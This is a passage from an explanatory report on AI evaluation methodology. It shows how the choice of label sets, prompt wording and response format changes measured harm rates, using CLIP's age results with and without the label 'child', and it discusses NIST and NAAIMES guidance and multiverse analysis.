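Language models receive the label set in a prompt, so the evaluator also has to choose the wording and order of the options. Multi-prompt evaluation runs the same items with several versions of the prompt and reports the spread of the results. FormatSpread, described earlier, does this for formatting alone.

The spread still needs a summary, and the choice of summary can decide which model looks safer. In this invented example, two models each take the same test with five prompts:

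| | Harm rate with each prompt | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4%, 4%, 5%, 5%, 6% | 4.8% | 6% |
| Model B | 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 15% | 4.2% | 15% |

Model B has the lower average rate and does better with four of the five prompts, so it is the better choice for a company that will always use one of those four. Model A is safer if users write their own prompts and a rate of 15% would be unacceptable. Reporting all five rates lets each reader use the figure that fits their case.

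Evaluators tend to choose variations that seem reasonable to them, so it also helps to let someone else choose. Khan and colleagues call for red-teaming of evaluation results, in which testers try to make a finding fail. Their own experiment did this by giving GPT-4o a "No preference" option, which made a published ranking of nationalities disappear.

### A worked example from the CLIP age results

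OpenAI's researchers published the harm rates by age both with and without "child" as a candidate label, so their table can serve as a small multiverse analysis with two specifications.

Both label sets are defensible for different purposes. The list without "child" makes results easier to compare with other work on FairFace, and it represents what a developer might write if they forgot that some people in photographs are children. The list with "child" is closer to what a competent developer of a photo-sorting program would write.

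The next table checks five conclusions that a reader might draw from the results.

| Conclusion | Without "child" | With "child" | Holds in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 3–9 have a higher harm rate than people in their forties | 35.0% and 18.5% | 4.3% and 18.2% | No |
| Teenagers have a higher rate than people in their forties | 29.5% and 18.5% | 14.7% and 18.2% | No |
| Ages 3–9 have a higher rate than ages 0–2 | 35.0% and 30.3% | 4.3% and 2.3% | Yes |
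| People in their fifties have a higher rate than people in their thirties | 19.1% and 13.9% | 18.6% and 13.4% | Yes |
| People over 70 have the lowest rate among adults | 10.4% | 9.4% | Yes |

A short, accurate report would state that CLIP gave a harmful label to 35.0% of children aged three to nine when "child" was not on the list of labels, and to 4.3% when it was. It would also state that these children received harmful labels more often than adults in the first case and less often in the second. It could add that the differences among adults hardly changed.

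Getting the same result with two label sets only weakly supports a conclusion, particularly when the added label is irrelevant to most of the people compared. Adding "child" was unlikely to change the results for people in their fifties, but adding "grandfather" and "grandmother" might, and the conclusion about people in their fifties and thirties might then no longer hold.

Adding harmless labels can't raise a top-1 harm rate for CLIP, so the rate for ages three to nine would stay at 4.3% or lower however many were added to the list with "child". Adding any harmless label to the shorter list might lower its 35.0% rate. Before publishing a high harm rate, an evaluator should therefore look for missing harmless labels. If the rate is low, the evaluator should check whether it rises after removing harmless labels that a real program might lack and adding insults that the list left out.

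### What a confidence interval leaves out

Evaluators often report uncertainty as a confidence interval. In OpenAI's test, 4.9% of photographs received a non-human label, and Agarwal and colleagues give an interval of 4.6% to 5.4%. The interval describes how much the rate might vary with a different sample of similar photographs. Every calculation behind it uses the same 21 labels, so it doesn't show how the rate would change if a 22nd were added.

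If the test included 1,000 children aged three to nine, the 95% intervals would be roughly 32% to 38% without the label "child" and 3% to 6% with it. Each interval correctly describes the sampling uncertainty for its own list of labels, but neither comes close to including the other result. With 100,000 children, the intervals would shrink to about 34.7% to 35.3% and 4.2% to 4.4%, but the gap between the two results would be as large as before.

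Better sampling statistics do not solve the problem of label choice. NIST's AI 800-3 report recommends generalized linear mixed models, which can separate sources of variation in benchmark scores, such as question difficulty. NIST demonstrated this approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and found that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current methods. An evaluator could add the label set as another source of variation. But the usual interpretation would require the label sets to be a random sample from a larger population, and nobody knows what that population is or how likely each set would be. It is more honest to publish a sampling interval for each label set, followed by the range across label sets, without attaching a probability to the range.

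### Guidance and practice in 2026

Official guidance on these questions is new. NIST invited comments until March 31, 2026, on AI 800-2, a draft about automated benchmark tests of language models. Its notice for the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

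The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Japan, built on this draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026). The network asks evaluators to decide and report why they are running a test and to define precisely what it measures. If they revise a prompt or scoring guide, they should record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. They should also check automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample.

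NAAIMES distinguishes between producing answers and scoring them. The scoring criteria and graders should be the same for every model. Prompts may differ if the purpose is to find out the most a model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. Varying prompts needs care when measuring harm rates, because if an evaluator adjusts each model's prompt until the answers look sensible, some models may get more chances than others to avoid an insult.

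NAAIMES excludes evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so a test of how often a model insults people formally falls outside its guidance. It also excludes tests of agents, the building of new tests and the interpretation of results. Its advice on documentation applies just as well to those cases, but no evaluator could cite it as a rule about label sets. NAAIMES also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility, which are broader demands than a list of what to disclose.

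Gringras recommends that evaluators state the response format with every safety score and report multiple-choice and open-ended results together. According to Gringras, no major standard requires this, including NIST's draft and the EU's AI Act. Model cards, in which developers describe a new model and its test results, have a similar gap. Their safety scores come from direct calls to the model and depend on the format of the questions. Academic papers often omit even basic details. In an audit Gringras cites, only 18.4% of 4,766 papers that evaluate language models stated when the evaluation took place.

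### What a report should contain

The table lists recommendations from published guidance and from the studies. Items marked "Inference" are additions that follow from the evidence on label sets.

| What to report | In the CLIP test | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose of the test | Finding out whether demeaning labels affect some groups more | NAAIMES |
| The real use that justifies the main label set | Sorting photographs of people of all ages | Inference |
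| Every label, its exact wording and where the list came from | FairFace classes plus seven harmful labels | Inference |
| Which labels count as harmful, and for whom | Four non-human labels and three for crime | Inference |
| The response format | A fixed list | Gringras |
| Neutral options | None | Inference |
| The treatment of unreadable answers | Not applicable | Gringras |
| The scoring rule and any cut-off | Top-1 rule | NAAIMES |
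| How the groups were formed, with results for other groupings | Majority judgement of three online workers | Simson and colleagues; naming the judges is an inference |
| The grader's instructions and agreement with people | No separate grader | NAAIMES for the human check; publishing the instructions is an inference |
| Alternatives tried, in order, with their results | "Child" added after the first run | NAAIMES and Steegen et al. |
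| The saved answers or scores | One similarity score for each photograph and label | Inference |

How an evaluation counts unreadable answers can change the direction of a result. On multiple-choice questions, one of Gringras's scaffolds lowered Gemini 3 Pro's safety rate by 1.6 percentage points when unreadable answers counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points when Gringras left them out. An evaluation can report both figures with one extra line.

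An evaluation can give an equally specific reason for its format. Okada and colleagues used paired statements in their personality test because models tend to pick flattering answers. They had two language models rate how desirable each statement was on a nine-point scale, then built 30 pairs whose ratings differed by no more than 0.18 points. Readers can check whether models do favor flattering answers and how closely the pairs are matched. An evaluator who pairs "criminal" with "innocent person" could likewise measure how often a model chooses each label for photographs that show no evidence of either.

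If an evaluator publishes the saved answers or similarity scores, other people can test choices that the evaluator didn't think of. This matters because no list of choices is complete. *ForkSCOPE* cites a 2022 study in which many research teams analysed the same data, and the choices its organisers could identify left 95.2% of the variation in results unexplained. For photographs of real people, evaluators can often publish the scores even when they can't publish the pictures.

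### Cost, padding and averages

Computing every combination may take too much compute. Suppose an evaluator wants to try three sentence templates and five optional harmless labels, each of which can be on or off the list. That makes 32 × 3 = 96 specifications. With CLIP, the extra lists take almost no compute because the evaluator can reuse saved scores. With a language model, every specification is a new prompt, so a test with 10,000 items would need 960,000 calls.

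Evaluators can reduce the work in several ways. Under the top-1 rule with fixed scores, each group's harm rate is highest when the list has none of the optional harmless labels and lowest when it has all five, so two lists are enough to find the range for each template. Disparities don't follow this pattern, and finding their range may require all 32 lists. For other kinds of test, an evaluator can try a random sample of the specifications. When Simson and colleagues used 1% of their 61,440 programs, their estimates of how much each choice mattered had an average correlation of 0.996 with the estimates from the full set. The ranking of the less important choices was much less reliable, with a correlation of 0.529. A small sample can therefore identify the choices that matter most, though it may miss the most extreme results.

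Simson and colleagues also see value in even just listing the choices and considering alternatives, which takes almost no effort. An evaluator who had written down "Which ages does this list describe?" might have noticed, without running any tests, that the label "child" was missing.

A more serious objection is that bad specifications can make the range meaningless. Including one list with only harmful words and another with none would produce a range of 0% to 100% for every model, which a company could use to dismiss any unwelcome finding as an artifact. Del Giudice and Gangestad warn that a multiverse can hide a real effect among poorly justified alternatives. Good justifications may be scarce. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, observe that researchers' choices are often defensible but seldom have a strong basis in theory. A practical requirement for including a label set is that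 someone can name a program or developer that would use it, or an earlier test that did. Steegen et al. met a similar standard by taking their options from published papers where they could.

*Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) points out that evaluators can also shape the range by omitting specifications. It proposes having many people suggest the options. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) used AI agents instead, because listing options by hand is slow and reflects one analyst's ideas. Agents with opposing viewpoints analysed the same survey data on immigration and welfare and produced 4,392 specifications. Their assigned viewpoints influenced their choices, so a list from a single person or agent is likely to be one-sided. In a label test, the evaluator could ask the model's developer and a critic of the model to contribute label sets, and record who proposed each one.

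Averaging the results would not settle such disagreements. The average of 4.3% and 35.0% is about 20%, which CLIP produced with neither list. The average also depends on how many lists of each kind the evaluator includes. If nine lists gave 4.3% and one gave 35.0%, the average would be 7.4%, and reversing those proportions would raise it to 31.9%. Anyone who chooses the lists can therefore control the average, so the individual results need to be available.

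### One label set for one use

Some evaluators would prefer a single label set that matches a real use. If a company sells a program that sorts photographs into 12 fixed categories, its customers will never see results from other label sets. Testing those 12 categories on the kinds of photographs those customers use gives a more useful harm rate than testing hundreds of specifications. The evaluator can use the effort saved to test more photographs or check the grader.

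This argument is convincing for a finished product with a fixed list of labels, but much weaker for a model like CLIP, whose users write their own lists. Even with a fixed list, the evaluator has to choose which groups to compare and which labels to count as harmful.

In most cases, the main result should come from one specification, chosen in advance for a stated use. The report should also show the alternatives that a real user or critic would likely try. For the 12-category program, those might be a different grouping by age and a stricter definition of harm. If the company later adds or renames a category, the evaluator has to run the test again, because the old harm rate describes a program the company no longer sells.
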